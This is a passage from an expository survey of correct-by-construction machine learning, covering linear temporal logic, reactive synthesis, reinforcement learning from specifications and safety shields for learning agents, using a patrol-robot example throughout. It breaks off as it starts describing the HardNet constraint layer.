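# Correct-by-construction machine learning from formal specifications, and the place of reinforcement learning for linear temporal logic

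## What it means to build a learned system to a specification

Correct-by-construction machine learning is a family of methods for building trained systems so that the way they are built makes them meet a precise written requirement. Engineers ordinarily train a system first, then test it and infer from the tests how it will behave elsewhere. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum that starts with neural networks trained without any requirements, whose assurance must come entirely from outside the network. Further along, developers use requirements as soft or hard constraints during training, or verify the network after training. At the far end, the requirement is part of the network's architecture, and the paper calls such networks "verified by design".

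Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. A designer who wants a warehouse robot to carry boxes without hitting anything has to choose the reward for a delivery, the penalty for a collision, and when to give each. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designing rewards this way conflates stating what the robot should accomplish with giving it hints that help it learn. They propose writing the task as a logical formula, such as "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles", and leaving the hints to the learning method.

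### Requirements as formulas

A specification is a requirement written in a formal language with exact rules of meaning, so every possible behaviour either meets it or fails it. Writing one first requires a model of the system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the classical model, a discrete transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that determines which states each action can lead to from a given state, and a set of starting states. It adds atomic propositions, which are the simplest true-or-false statements about a state, and a labelling function, which maps each state to the set of propositions true there. A run is a sequence of states that the transitions allow, and for most of what follows it is infinite. Whether a run meets the specification depends only on the sequence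 of labels along it.

For example, a patrol robot might work on a floor divided into a ten-by-ten grid of cells. At each step it can move one cell north, south, east or west, or wait. One cell is labeled a, another b and a third c, and the other 97 have no label. The robot must visit a and b again and again and never enter c.

Labels also work for machines with continuous states. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) defines each proposition as "g(s) > 0" for some function g of the robot's state s. For example, if g is the squared speed limit of a joint minus its squared speed, the proposition is true exactly while the joint's speed stays below the limit. In every case, the method takes the labelling function as given. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that they can evaluate each basic proposition in each state, and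 describe this assumption as common in the literature. If the patrol robot's camera mistakes c for bare floor, a proof that the robot never enters c covers only the cells that the camera marks as c.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". On an infinite run, judged from the present step, they have these meanings:

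- X p ("next p") is true if p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually p") is true if p holds at some step, now or later.
- G p ("always p") is true if p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q") is true if q holds at some step, now or later, and p holds at every step before that one.

Any LTL formula can take the place of p or q. A nested formula holds at a given step if the run from that step onward satisfies it. Next and until are enough to define the other temporal operators. Bozkurt and colleagues define F p as "true U p" and G p as "not eventually not p".

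Nesting is what makes the patrol expressible. F a means only that the robot reaches a at least once. G F a means that at every step a visit to a still lies ahead (or is happening now), which is possible only if the robot visits a infinitely often. Reversing the two operators gives something quite different: F G a holds if from some step onwards the robot stays on a for ever. The whole requirement is

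G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

In one run, the robot reaches a at step 7 and b at step 19, returns to a at step 31, and repeats this 24-step loop forever without entering c. From any step, it visits both a and b within the next 24 steps, so G F a and G F b are true. G ¬c is also true, so the run satisfies the formula. In a second run, the robot does the same for a thousand loops, but stays at a forever after arriving there at step 24,007. It never enters c, and G F a is true because the robot is at a at every later step. But it last visits b at step 23,995, so no visit to b follows from step 23,996 onwards. G F b is therefore false, and so is the whole formula.

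Manganaris and colleagues give a richer example of the same kind. A robot in an office building must visit two offices infinitely often, go to the break room at least once, and stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy. The conference room rule needs brackets, G (busy → ¬conference), but the paper omits them. By the usual convention, G binds more tightly than the arrow, so the rule as printed would keep the robot out of the conference room only at the first step, and only if the room were busy forever.

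### Safety, liveness and deadlines

An observer watching a run can detect violations of some parts of the patrol formula but not others. G ¬c is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If the robot enters c at step 12, it has violated the property by then, and nothing it does later can repair that. G F b is a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because however long the robot has stayed away from b, it could still go back. At step 24,000 the two runs above are indistinguishable, although only one satisfies the formula.

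An observer can therefore refute G ¬c but never confirm it. A single visit to a confirms F a, but no amount of waiting can refute it. The observer can neither confirm nor refute G F b. No test of any length can establish that a robot satisfies the patrol formula, so establishing this requires reasoning from a model of the robot and its surroundings.

Many tasks have deadlines, which remove this difficulty. A formula is finite-horizon, or finitary, if some fixed number H of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Visit a and then b within 200 steps, without entering c" is finite-horizon; F a is not, because no H chosen in advance is enough for every run. Signal temporal logic extends LTL to real-valued quantities that change continuously, and allows a time interval on each operator, so a deadline can be part of the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a small language,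 SPECTRL, with four constructions: reach a set of states, do a task while staying inside a safe set, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use episodes of fixed length and distinguish reaching a goal once ("achieve") from reaching it and remaining there to the end ("conquer"). Their operator for comfort, "encourage", counts as true whatever the robot does, so an uncomfortable ride never counts as a failed task.

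Jothimurugan and colleagues hold that finite-horizon formulas are often sufficient in practice. This is plausible for a robot that works in shifts. But such a formula doesn't restrict what the robot does after the deadline, so a robot that meets the 200-step version of the patrol may drive into c at step 201. Tasks such as repeatedly monitoring an area are infinite-horizon, and adding a deadline changes the requirement.

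### From Church's problem to reactive synthesis

The problem of computing a system from its specification is older than temporal logic. According to *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2024), the logician Alonzo Church posed it in 1957. The task is to find a finite-memory procedure that turns an infinite sequence of inputs into an infinite sequence of outputs, so that inputs and outputs together meet a given specification. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) dates the problem to 1963 and credits Michael Rabin and, independently, Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber with solving it in 1969. Büchi and Landweber treated the task as a game between the system and its environment. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out, however, that Church did not explicitly limit his question to finite-state systems, and that researchers narrowed it in this way after Büchi and Landweber's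 solution.

Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL) gave the field a more convenient language for specifications. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the subject from the early solutions of the 1960s to practical tools. The modern problem is called reactive synthesis. A reactive system, such as a bus controller or a robot, receives inputs and produces outputs without end, and the task is to compute a program for it that satisfies a given LTL formula. Pnueli and Roni Rosner's method translates the formula into an automaton (a finite-state machine that tracks progress on the formula), makes the automaton deterministic, and turns it into a game between the system and its environment. The method then solves the game, and a winning strategy for the system serves as the program.

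In Pnueli's slides *Synthesis of Designs* (2006), a synthesised module must meet its specification in every possible environment, including hostile ones. Some consistent specifications therefore have no program that implements them. For example, a specification might require a controller to grant access now if and only if a request will arrive later. This is satisfiable, because some sequences of grants and requests fit the rule, but a controller could follow it only by knowing the future. A synthesis algorithm can detect and report that such a specification is unrealisable, which testing a finished program could not do.

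Pnueli and Rosner proved that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The function 2^(2^n), for example, is 256 at n = 3 and over four billion at n = 5. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) reports that this result discouraged work on tools for a time, and that fragments of temporal logic with efficient algorithms later helped revive it. Researchers have also looked for more compact ways to represent the game, and for methods that accept only small programs as solutions. Even so, *Reactive Synthesis* described the technique in 2018 as less widespread than model checking, which explores all executions of a model of an existing program and either confirms the specification or produces a counterexample.

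### When the environment is unknown

Suppose the patrol robot's wheels sometimes spin, so that a move leaves it where it was. Reactive synthesis treats the spinning as the environment's choice, and no program can satisfy G F a if the environment spins the wheels at every step. Spinning on a real floor is not adversarial, so it is more reasonable to give it a probability at each move, say one in ten. The probability that the wheels spin forever is then zero, and a robot that keeps circling between a and b satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1.

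The standard model for such settings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A fixed policy determines a probability distribution over runs, and the satisfaction probability of a formula φ is the probability that a run drawn from this distribution satisfies φ. RL from a specification aims to find a policy that maximizes this probability.

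Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the definition with a four-state example. From the starting state, one action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. The other action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step. For the formula "eventually at the goal", the first action has satisfaction probability 0.5 and the second has satisfaction probability 1, however small ε is. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that all runs through the waiting state reach the goal, but one run stays there for ever and violates the formula. Because that run has probability zero, satisfying a formula with probability 1 is slightly weaker than satisfying it on every run, even when no learning is involved.

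Over an infinite horizon, a fixed risk of failure that recurs for ever reduces the satisfaction probability to 0, however small the risk is. Suppose a wet shortcut between a and b runs beside c, and the robot has a one per cent chance of sliding into c on each crossing. It survives 100 crossings with probability 0.99^100, about 37 per cent, and 1,000 crossings with probability of about 4 in 100,000. If it uses the shortcut for ever, its satisfaction probability is 0, whereas taking a longer dry route gives a probability of 1. A patrol that fails after ten years violates the formula just as one that fails at once does.

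Policies may also need memory. If the robot travels between a and b through the same corridor in both directions, a rule that assigns one fixed action to each cell will always send it the same way through the corridor, so it will never complete a second round. The robot has to remember which of the two cells it visited last. Finite memory is always enough for LTL formulas, as Bozkurt and colleagues note, and an automaton built from the formula can supply it.

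RL assumes that the transition probabilities are unknown. If they were known, an algorithm could compute a best policy directly from them. In Jothimurugan and colleagues' account, the learner is given the states, the actions, the distribution of starting states and a simulator, which may be a computer model or the physical robot itself. The simulator has two functions. Reset puts the system into a starting state, and step carries out an action and returns the next state. The learner can estimate how often each outcome follows an action by trying the action many times, but it may miss rare outcomes. A learner that crosses the wet shortcut 50 times has about a 60 per cent chance of encountering no slide, and would then have no direct evidence that the shortcut is worse than the dry route.

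Learning also changes the controller. In classical synthesis, the algorithm is proved correct, and that proof covers every program it returns. A learned controller is usually a deep neural network trained by approximate optimisation. Manganaris and colleagues note that such networks are hard to interpret, generalise poorly outside their training conditions, and are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the choice between symbolic and learned components as a compromise, because symbolic components are often easier to verify but learned ones typically scale better. Builders of learned systems thus give up two things the classical guarantee relies on: a complete description of the environment and a controller simple enough to reason about. The methods differ mainly in which of these they try to restore and what they assume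 in order to do so.

### What is correct by construction?

The phrase "correct by construction" came to machine learning from reactive synthesis, and what it describes has changed. Manganaris and colleagues use it in the original sense, for programs that a synthesis procedure generates from a specification. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* uses it for controllers of hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous physics. In RL terms, a controller is a policy, so the claim here is about behaviour. The controller keeps the robot out of c, provided that the model of the robot is right.

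Bozkurt and colleagues apply "correct by construction" to a learning objective. They derive rewards from an LTL formula so that a policy's expected return approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, goes to 1. They prove that this objective is correct, but training may still fail to find a policy that does well on it. They report that conventional methods, which train on LTL rewards without gradients from the simulator, fail to learn workable policies on their robotic tasks because an agent may wander for a very long time before it earns any reward. A patrol robot could come out of such training circling aimlessly, or parked in c, and the objective would still be correct by construction. Their claim that specifying properties in LTL "inherently prevents mismatches" between intended and learned behaviour holds only if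 the formula captures the intention and the optimiser comes close to the best policy.

Berducci and Grosu call a policy update routine correct by construction if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the old one on any safety requirement. Their algorithm starts with a policy already in use and a set of runs recorded with it. It trains a candidate policy on one part of the runs and uses the other part to estimate how often the candidate would violate each safety requirement, giving early violations more weight than late ones. It then computes an upper confidence bound on each estimate. If every bound is below the corresponding figure for the old policy, the algorithm returns the candidate. If no candidate passes, it returns the old policy.

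This assurance is useful to someone who must update a working machine, but it only compares the new routine with the old one. If the patrol robot enters c on 30 per cent of its shifts, a routine that leaves the rate at 30 per cent meets the definition. The proof also assumes that the averaged estimates follow a normal distribution, which Berducci and Grosu consider reasonable for large samples. The probability δ applies to each update separately. The simplest way to combine the guarantees is to add up the chances of error, and with δ at 0.05 these reach 1 after twenty updates, so no guarantee remains.

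The meaning of the phrase therefore depends on which object it describes. A correct program or policy guarantees how the robot behaves within the model. A correct objective determines which policy is best but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. A correct update routine limits how much worse each version can be than the last. Only the claim about the program or policy justifies concluding that the robot stays out of c.

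### Guarantees from strong to weak

Claims about learned systems also differ in strength. In rough order, from the strongest to the weakest:

- Every run satisfies the formula, whatever the environment does within the model; this is what reactive synthesis offers.
- The satisfaction probability is at least a stated figure, such as 0.99.
- The policy is probably approximately correct (PAC): after a known, finite number of samples it is, with a stated confidence, within a stated distance of the best policy available.
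- The guarantee is asymptotic: the policy becomes optimal as training continues without end, with no promise about any particular moment.
- The policy has a measured success rate: it satisfied the formula in a certain share of trial runs.

The order is rough because some of these claims are about different quantities. A PAC guarantee compares the policy with the best one possible. If even the best policy satisfies the formula only 60 per cent of the time, a policy that does so 55 per cent of the time may count as approximately correct, though a threshold of 0.99 would rule it out. A measured rate can be informative for finite tasks. For example, if a fixed policy completes 1,000 independent trials of a 200-step task without a failure, its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Satisfaction of G F a cannot be measured this way because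 no trial reaches the end of an infinite run, so experimenters have to count something else, such as completed rounds.

Methods often give up a stronger guarantee for better performance. Jothimurugan and colleagues' algorithm, DiRL, breaks a SPECTRL formula into a graph of smaller tasks, learns a policy for each, and looks for the path through the graph with the highest chance of success. They say it no longer guarantees an optimal policy, but they report that it outperformed earlier methods on a robotic pick-and-place task with fewer than 400,000 samples.

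When a guarantee holds matters as much as how strong it is. Berducci and Grosu distinguish research that seeks a safe policy at the end of training from research that seeks safety throughout training. They separate both from their own concern, the safety of the algorithm that decides which policies to release. PAC and asymptotic guarantees normally apply to the result of training and allow any number of violations along the way. A learner with no information about the floor may have to slide into c to detect that the shortcut is wet. A shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions before the robot takes them, can protect the robot from the first step of training, but only if someone already knows enough about the floor to say which actions are unsafe.

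Early mistakes do little harm in a computer simulation. Berducci and Grosu use this in one version of their algorithm, which first learns a model of the environment from recorded data and then trains the policy on runs that the model predicts. The final policy then depends on how well the model matches the world. A robot that learns on the real floor avoids that dependence, but its mistakes have physical consequences, and a guarantee for its final policy does not limit how often it enters c before training ends.

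## The case for computing safe behaviour before learning starts

A designer who cannot accept violations during training has to rule them out before training begins. One approach is to compute, from a model of the robot and its surroundings, which actions could lead to a violation, and to let the learner choose only among the rest. If the model is correct, this guarantees that no permitted action ever leads to a violation, which trial runs cannot guarantee. Trial runs are still useful for learning about speed, comfort or an operator's preferences, which designers find hard to write down and where early mistakes do little harm.

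### Learning inside a permissive strategy

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, divide the work in this way. They assume the rules are fixed and known. A self-driving car, for example, must keep to its lane and stop at red lights. They assume the measure of performance is unknown, perhaps because it depends on an operator who reveals it only by rewarding some of the car's actions. They model the car and its surroundings as a turn-based game. Each action leads to exactly one next state, the environment may make any move in the model, and the car wins a run if the run satisfies a given LTL formula.

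Before learning starts, an algorithm computes a permissive strategy, which gives a set of allowed actions for each situation instead of a single action. The system wins, meaning it satisfies the formula, whichever allowed action it picks each time. By definition, a permissive strategy also includes every winning strategy that works without memory, and a maximally permissive strategy includes those that need memory too. The algorithm then removes every move that the permissive strategy doesn't allow. Every run of the remaining game satisfies the formula, so a learner can explore it freely.

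The learner uses maximin-Q learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows action a in state s. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the next state multiplied by the discount factor γ. That value is the largest estimate in the next state if the car moves next, and the smallest if the environment does. The estimates therefore describe the reward the car can get against the least helpful environment, and under standard conditions they converge to the optimal values. The formula holds from the first step of training, but performance becomes optimal only in the limit.

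The learner can find the best strategy only if the permissive strategy includes it. Wen and colleagues prove both correctness and optimality for formulas of the form φ₀ ∧ G φ₁, in which φ₀ and φ₁ combine basic propositions about the current and next steps. Both "never enter c" and "never spend two steps in a row in the doorway" have this form. For such formulas, the time needed to find a maximally permissive strategy grows linearly with the size of the game and of the formula. Other safety formulas also have maximally permissive strategies, but computing one can take doubly exponential time. For formulas with liveness requirements, the learned strategy is still correct but may perform worse than the best winning strategy.

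In the first experiment by Wen and colleagues, two robots take turns moving on a square grid. The learning robot must never collide with the other robot, and it has to discover that it earns a reward of 1 whenever it ends a move diagonally next to the other. On a four-by-four grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 when the robot was zero, one, two and three steps from such a position. These equal the upper bounds the researchers calculated for any strategy, so the learned strategy was optimal. On a ten-by-ten grid, computing the permissive strategy took 300 seconds on a laptop, and learning took another 772 seconds and about 15.6 million iterations.

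### How a classical shield works

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues turned this idea into a component that designers can attach to any learner, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Suppose the patrol robot must never enter c and never spend two steps in a row in a doorway d. A designer can build a shield for it in four steps:

1. Translate the requirement into a safety automaton, which detects violations. As Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it, this automaton accepts exactly those finite sequences of labels that no continuation can repair. Here it needs three states: "clear", "just in the doorway" and "violated".
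2. Build a safety abstraction, a model that keeps only what matters to the requirement. The robot's position and the places where it may skid belong in it. The contents of its boxes don't.
3. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game. The robot picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. An algorithm marks every "violated" state as losing. It then marks each state in which every action has at least one losing outcome, and repeats this until nothing changes.
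4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose outcomes all avoid the losing states.

Suppose a sloping cell lies beside c, and a robot on the slope may slide into c whatever it does. The third step marks the sloping cell as losing, and the fourth forbids any move that could end there, so the shield intervenes while the robot can still avoid c.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) distinguish two ways to apply the result. A pre-shield gives the learner the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the learner chose and replaces it if it is not allowed.

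*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) starts from two strong properties of the classical shield. The shield is safe, because every allowed action leads to a state that again has an allowed action. It is also maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a policy that already meets the requirement. These properties hold however the learner works, so the shield can protect a robot whose controller is an untrained neural network. They do depend on the abstraction of the environment, however. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) observes that designers often build this abstraction from a pessimistic view of the environment, and that classical shields are therefore practical only for known environments or simple requirements.

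### Why a limit on risk is harder to enforce

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. It would block the wet shortcut beside c, and this does no harm as long as a dry route exists. But if every route carries a one-in-a-million risk, the shield blocks every action. A designer may then prefer to limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce such a limit and keep both classical properties, safety and maximal permissiveness. Here, a shield is safe if every policy stays within the limit once shielded, and maximally permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that already stays within the limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which the two requirements conflict.

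In an example with a risk limit of 0.5, chance sends the agent to one of two branches with equal probability. On each branch, the agent can take a safe action or a bad action that leads straight to the bad state. A policy that takes the bad action on only one branch has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but taking it on both raises the risk to 1. Suppose the agent reaches the first branch and proposes the bad action. If the shield blocks this action, it alters the acceptable policy that takes the safe action on the second branch. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the bad action on the second branch, which alters the acceptable policy that takes the bad action only there. Each run passes through only one branch, so the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the other.

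The proof applies even to shields that record the whole run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. It doesn't cover setups where the agent has to declare its plans for both branches in advance.

#### Delta-shields

Many designers have used a simpler shield, the delta-shield, which checks each action separately. Let V_min(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from s, and let Q_min(s, a) be that probability if the agent takes action a in s and then acts as safely as possible. The delta-shield allows a if δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s), where δ is a constant the designer chooses.

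An example from Heck and colleagues shows why this does not guarantee a limit on the total risk. The agent passes two points at which it can take an extra 10 per cent risk, and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Its total risk is 10 per cent if it takes neither extra risk, 19 per cent if it takes one, and 27.1 per cent if it takes both. With a limit of 20 per cent, it can therefore take one extra risk but not both. At both points, V_min is 0.1 and Q_min for the risky action is 0.19. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both risks, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. With δ = 0.6 it blocks both, and no value of δ allows just one. If the agent passed twenty such points, the shield with δ = 0.5 would allow every extra risk, and the total would reach 89 per cent.

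#### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep an account of the whole run. Their optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk,

Σ Pr(h_k) · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k))

where h_k is the run up to step k, Pr(h_k) is the probability of that run, and d_k is the agent's choice in state s_k. It permits the agent's choices until this sum exceeds the limit minus V_min of the starting state. After that, it permits only the safest actions. The calculation treats the agent as if it had acted as safely as possible on every branch it did not visit. The optimistic shield therefore never interferes with an acceptable policy, but its safety guarantee is weak: some safe policy would have made the same choices along the run. In the two-branch example it permits the bad action on both branches, because each costs only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent reaches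 the bad state with certainty.

The pessimistic shield treats the agent as if it had acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It enforces the limit, but in the two-branch example it forbids the bad action on both branches. In the experiments it permitted the same actions as the classical shield.

A saturated shield lies between these. It enforces the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that limit. In the two-branch example, one saturated shield permits the bad action only on the first branch and another permits it only on the second. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but their general proof doesn't give an algorithm for finding one, so they approximate one from records of past runs. Starting with the classical shield, they take each recorded choice in turn, compute the risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would permit,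 and keep the choice only if that risk is within the limit. The shield is safe at every stage, but the result depends on the order of the records, because accepting one choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a better one later.

The same procedure can run online, while the agent is working, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, a run on either branch could unlock the bad action there, and the total risk would return to 1.

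Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models with three agents and three limits each. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward had a 24.0 per cent risk of reaching a bad state in the smaller of their two drone delivery tasks. The table gives this agent's risk under four shields and the share of its actions that each shield allowed. The additive delta-shield is a variant that limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio.

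| Shield | Risk, limit 5% | Actions allowed | Risk, limit 20% | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive delta-shield | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built online | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from records | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The additive delta-shield behaved almost like the classical shield at the lower limit and like no shield at the higher one. In a battery-management task, it blocked nothing even at a limit of 1 per cent, although the agent's risk was 47.9 per cent. The new shields offered little advantage when the drone agent acted at random, allowing 72 per cent of its actions, the same as the classical shield. This is probably because a shield built from recorded histories helps only when the agent repeats them, which a random agent rarely does. All these calculations use the exact transition probabilities,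 which a learner normally lacks.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the shield from samples, which answers the objection that designers who knew the environment well enough to compute a shield would have less need of learning. They collect many samples of each action in each state, from a simulator or earlier data, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. The intervals define a robust MDP, a model with a set of possible transition probabilities rather than exact ones. The shield must keep the risk within the limit p for every combination of probabilities in the set. If the true probabilities lie in the set, which happens with a stated confidence such as 95 per cent, the limit holds in the real environment during and after training.

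The shield enforces the limit through a violation budget, which is the probability of violation that the agent may still use. The budget starts at p or less. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state s′. The choice is allowed if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the set, is no greater than the current budget y:

max over P of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y

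Each v(s′) must also be at least the computed risk that the agent cannot avoid from s′, so a violating state always has a budget of 1.

Suppose the patrol robot has a budget of 5 per cent when it reaches the wet shortcut, and that 10 of 1,000 simulated crossings ended in c. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a slide, by the Clopper–Pearson method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. In the worst case, the robot enters c with probability 0.018 and otherwise reaches the far side with budget v. The rule requires 0.018 × 1 + 0.982 × v ≤ 0.05, so v can be at most 0.033. A second crossing reduces the budget to 0.015. A third would need at least 0.018, so the shield blocks it, and the robot must then take the dry route, which uses no budget. If the probability were known to be exactly 1 per cent, the shield would allow five crossings,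 three more than it allows with the estimate.

Using a point estimate instead of an interval can be dangerous. After 50 simulated crossings without a slide, the estimated risk is zero, and a shield based on it would allow unlimited crossings. But the confidence interval extends to about 7 per cent, so the robust shield would not allow even one. No interval can show that an outcome is impossible, so the method also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum transition probability. A guarantee for the whole model requires a higher confidence level for each interval than in this example, because any of the many intervals could be wrong.

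Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound. They also prove, under some further assumptions, that for every policy that is safe in the robust MDP, the shield permits one with nearly the same expected reward. The agent assigns the budgets before chance selects the next state, which probably explains why this result does not contradict the impossibility theorem. In the two-branch example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can give 1 to the first branch and 0 to the second, or the reverse. Either way, the agent indicates what it intends to do on both branches, and Heck and colleagues' shields never receive that information.

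The implementation doesn't use all this freedom. Good budget assignments are difficult to learn, so it spreads the spare budget evenly over the possible next states. On the two branches it would assign 0.5 to each, so the agent could take the bad action on either branch with probability at most 0.5. The tested shield is therefore more restrictive than the shield in the theorem.

The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level in every setting where the program could construct one. In the slippery variant of Pacman, small samples gave sets so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. Rewards under the robust shields were low with few samples and approached those under a shield with exact knowledge as the samples grew. Shields based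 on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit with small and moderate samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety over only 15 episodes per evaluation, averaged over three training runs, so a single failure changes one evaluation by almost seven percentage points. The failures of the point-estimate shields are informative, but the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

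Sampling a dangerous action requires taking it, and the 1,000 crossings above include ten slides into c. Without a simulator, the designer may have only records of an earlier controller. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct intervals from such a fixed dataset and use the resulting shield to restrict policy improvement. On four benchmarks, the shield in most cases prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but gives wider intervals. With 1,000 samples at 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, so if the observed slide rate is 1 per cent, the true rate could be as high as 5.3 per cent. Their shield also ignores the risk that the agent has already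 taken, so it limits the risk from each state onwards but not the total risk over a run.

Goodall and Belardinelli instead limit the total by giving each step its own risk threshold and requiring the thresholds to add up to no more than the overall limit. If an action would exceed its threshold, a backup policy trained only for safety takes over. If a limit of 5 per cent is split equally over 200 steps, each threshold is 0.025 per cent. The patrol robot could then never use the shortcut, although five crossings would fit within the overall limit. RECREG's guarantee weakens as less is known about the transition probabilities. With exact probabilities it holds from the start of training, with a model estimated from data it is statistical, and without a model they prove only that the method converges.

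### Why liveness is harder to shield

All these probabilistic shields enforce safety properties, or at most require the agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. A shield works by forbidding actions, but with a liveness property there is often no single action to forbid. For example, the patrol robot could stay at location a for ever if the shield always let it wait there, but forbidding it to wait at all would rule out many acceptable patrols.

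Wen and colleagues give a small game that isolates the problem. The agent earns a reward of 10 for each step it spends in one state, but the formula requires it to visit a second state, where it earns nothing. They conclude that an optimal winning strategy needs infinite memory. Even infinite memory would not help, because every winning strategy has to leave the first state at some step, and leaving one step later would always earn more.

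A deadline turns the liveness requirement into a safety requirement. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues required a robot on a three-by-three grid to visit one of two corners repeatedly. With an ordinary permissive strategy, the highest discounted reward was 5.74. They then added a counter that forced the robot to return within a fixed number of moves, so that a maximally permissive strategy existed. The reward rose to 8.09 with a maximum count of 4 and to 9.86 with a maximum of 20, close to the upper bound of 10. Learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276.

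This solution relies on every move succeeding. If the patrol robot's wheels spin on one move in ten, a long enough series of spins will eventually make it miss any fixed deadline. The robot would then satisfy "visit b again and again" with probability 1, but "visit b at least every 100 steps" with probability 0.

### What current tools can compute

Pranger and Könighofer's own program, Tempest, is the only tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Their Python library Tempestpy connects it to Gymnasium, an interface that many RL programs use. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. The model can be an MDP or a stochastic game, in which other players may act as adversaries. Tempestpy computes the risk of each action in each state and allows the actions whose risk is below the threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones.

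Because Tempestpy applies the threshold to each state separately, a shield with a threshold of 5 per cent would allow the patrol robot to take the wet shortcut every time. One crossing has a risk of 1 per cent, and the robot can always use the dry route afterwards. After six crossings, its total risk of entering c would exceed 5 per cent. The formal guarantee covers only individual decisions, so a user who needs to limit the risk over a whole run needs another method, such as a violation budget.

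Speed is a smaller obstacle, at least for models of moderate size. Heck and colleagues' prototype handled a drone model with 87,000 states. Computing the minimum risks took less than a second for each of their models, and even the slowest shield, the online one, checked at least 700 actions per second on one processor core.

Writing the model remains the larger task. Pranger and Könighofer automate it for MiniGridSafe, their collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and other moving agents. For other environments, the user has to write the model in the PRISM language and supply a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If that function classifies a wet floor as dry, the shield will use the risk figures for a dry floor.

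## The case for networks that satisfy constraints by design or carry a proof

A shield stays outside the policy it protects, so the policy itself may remain untrustworthy. Developers can also build the guarantee into the learned object. They can give a neural network a final layer that moves each output into a permitted set. To cover whole runs rather than single outputs, they can train the controller together with a certificate, a function over states whose properties prove that the controller meets its specification.

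### Correcting each output

*HardNet* (2024), by Youngjae Min and Navid Azizan, adds a constraint layer to an ordinary network. For an input x, the network computes a raw output y. The permitted outputs are those with A(x)y ≤ b(x), where each row of the matrix A(x) expresses one linear inequality, and both A and b may change with the input. The layer returns

y − A† · max(0, Ay − b)

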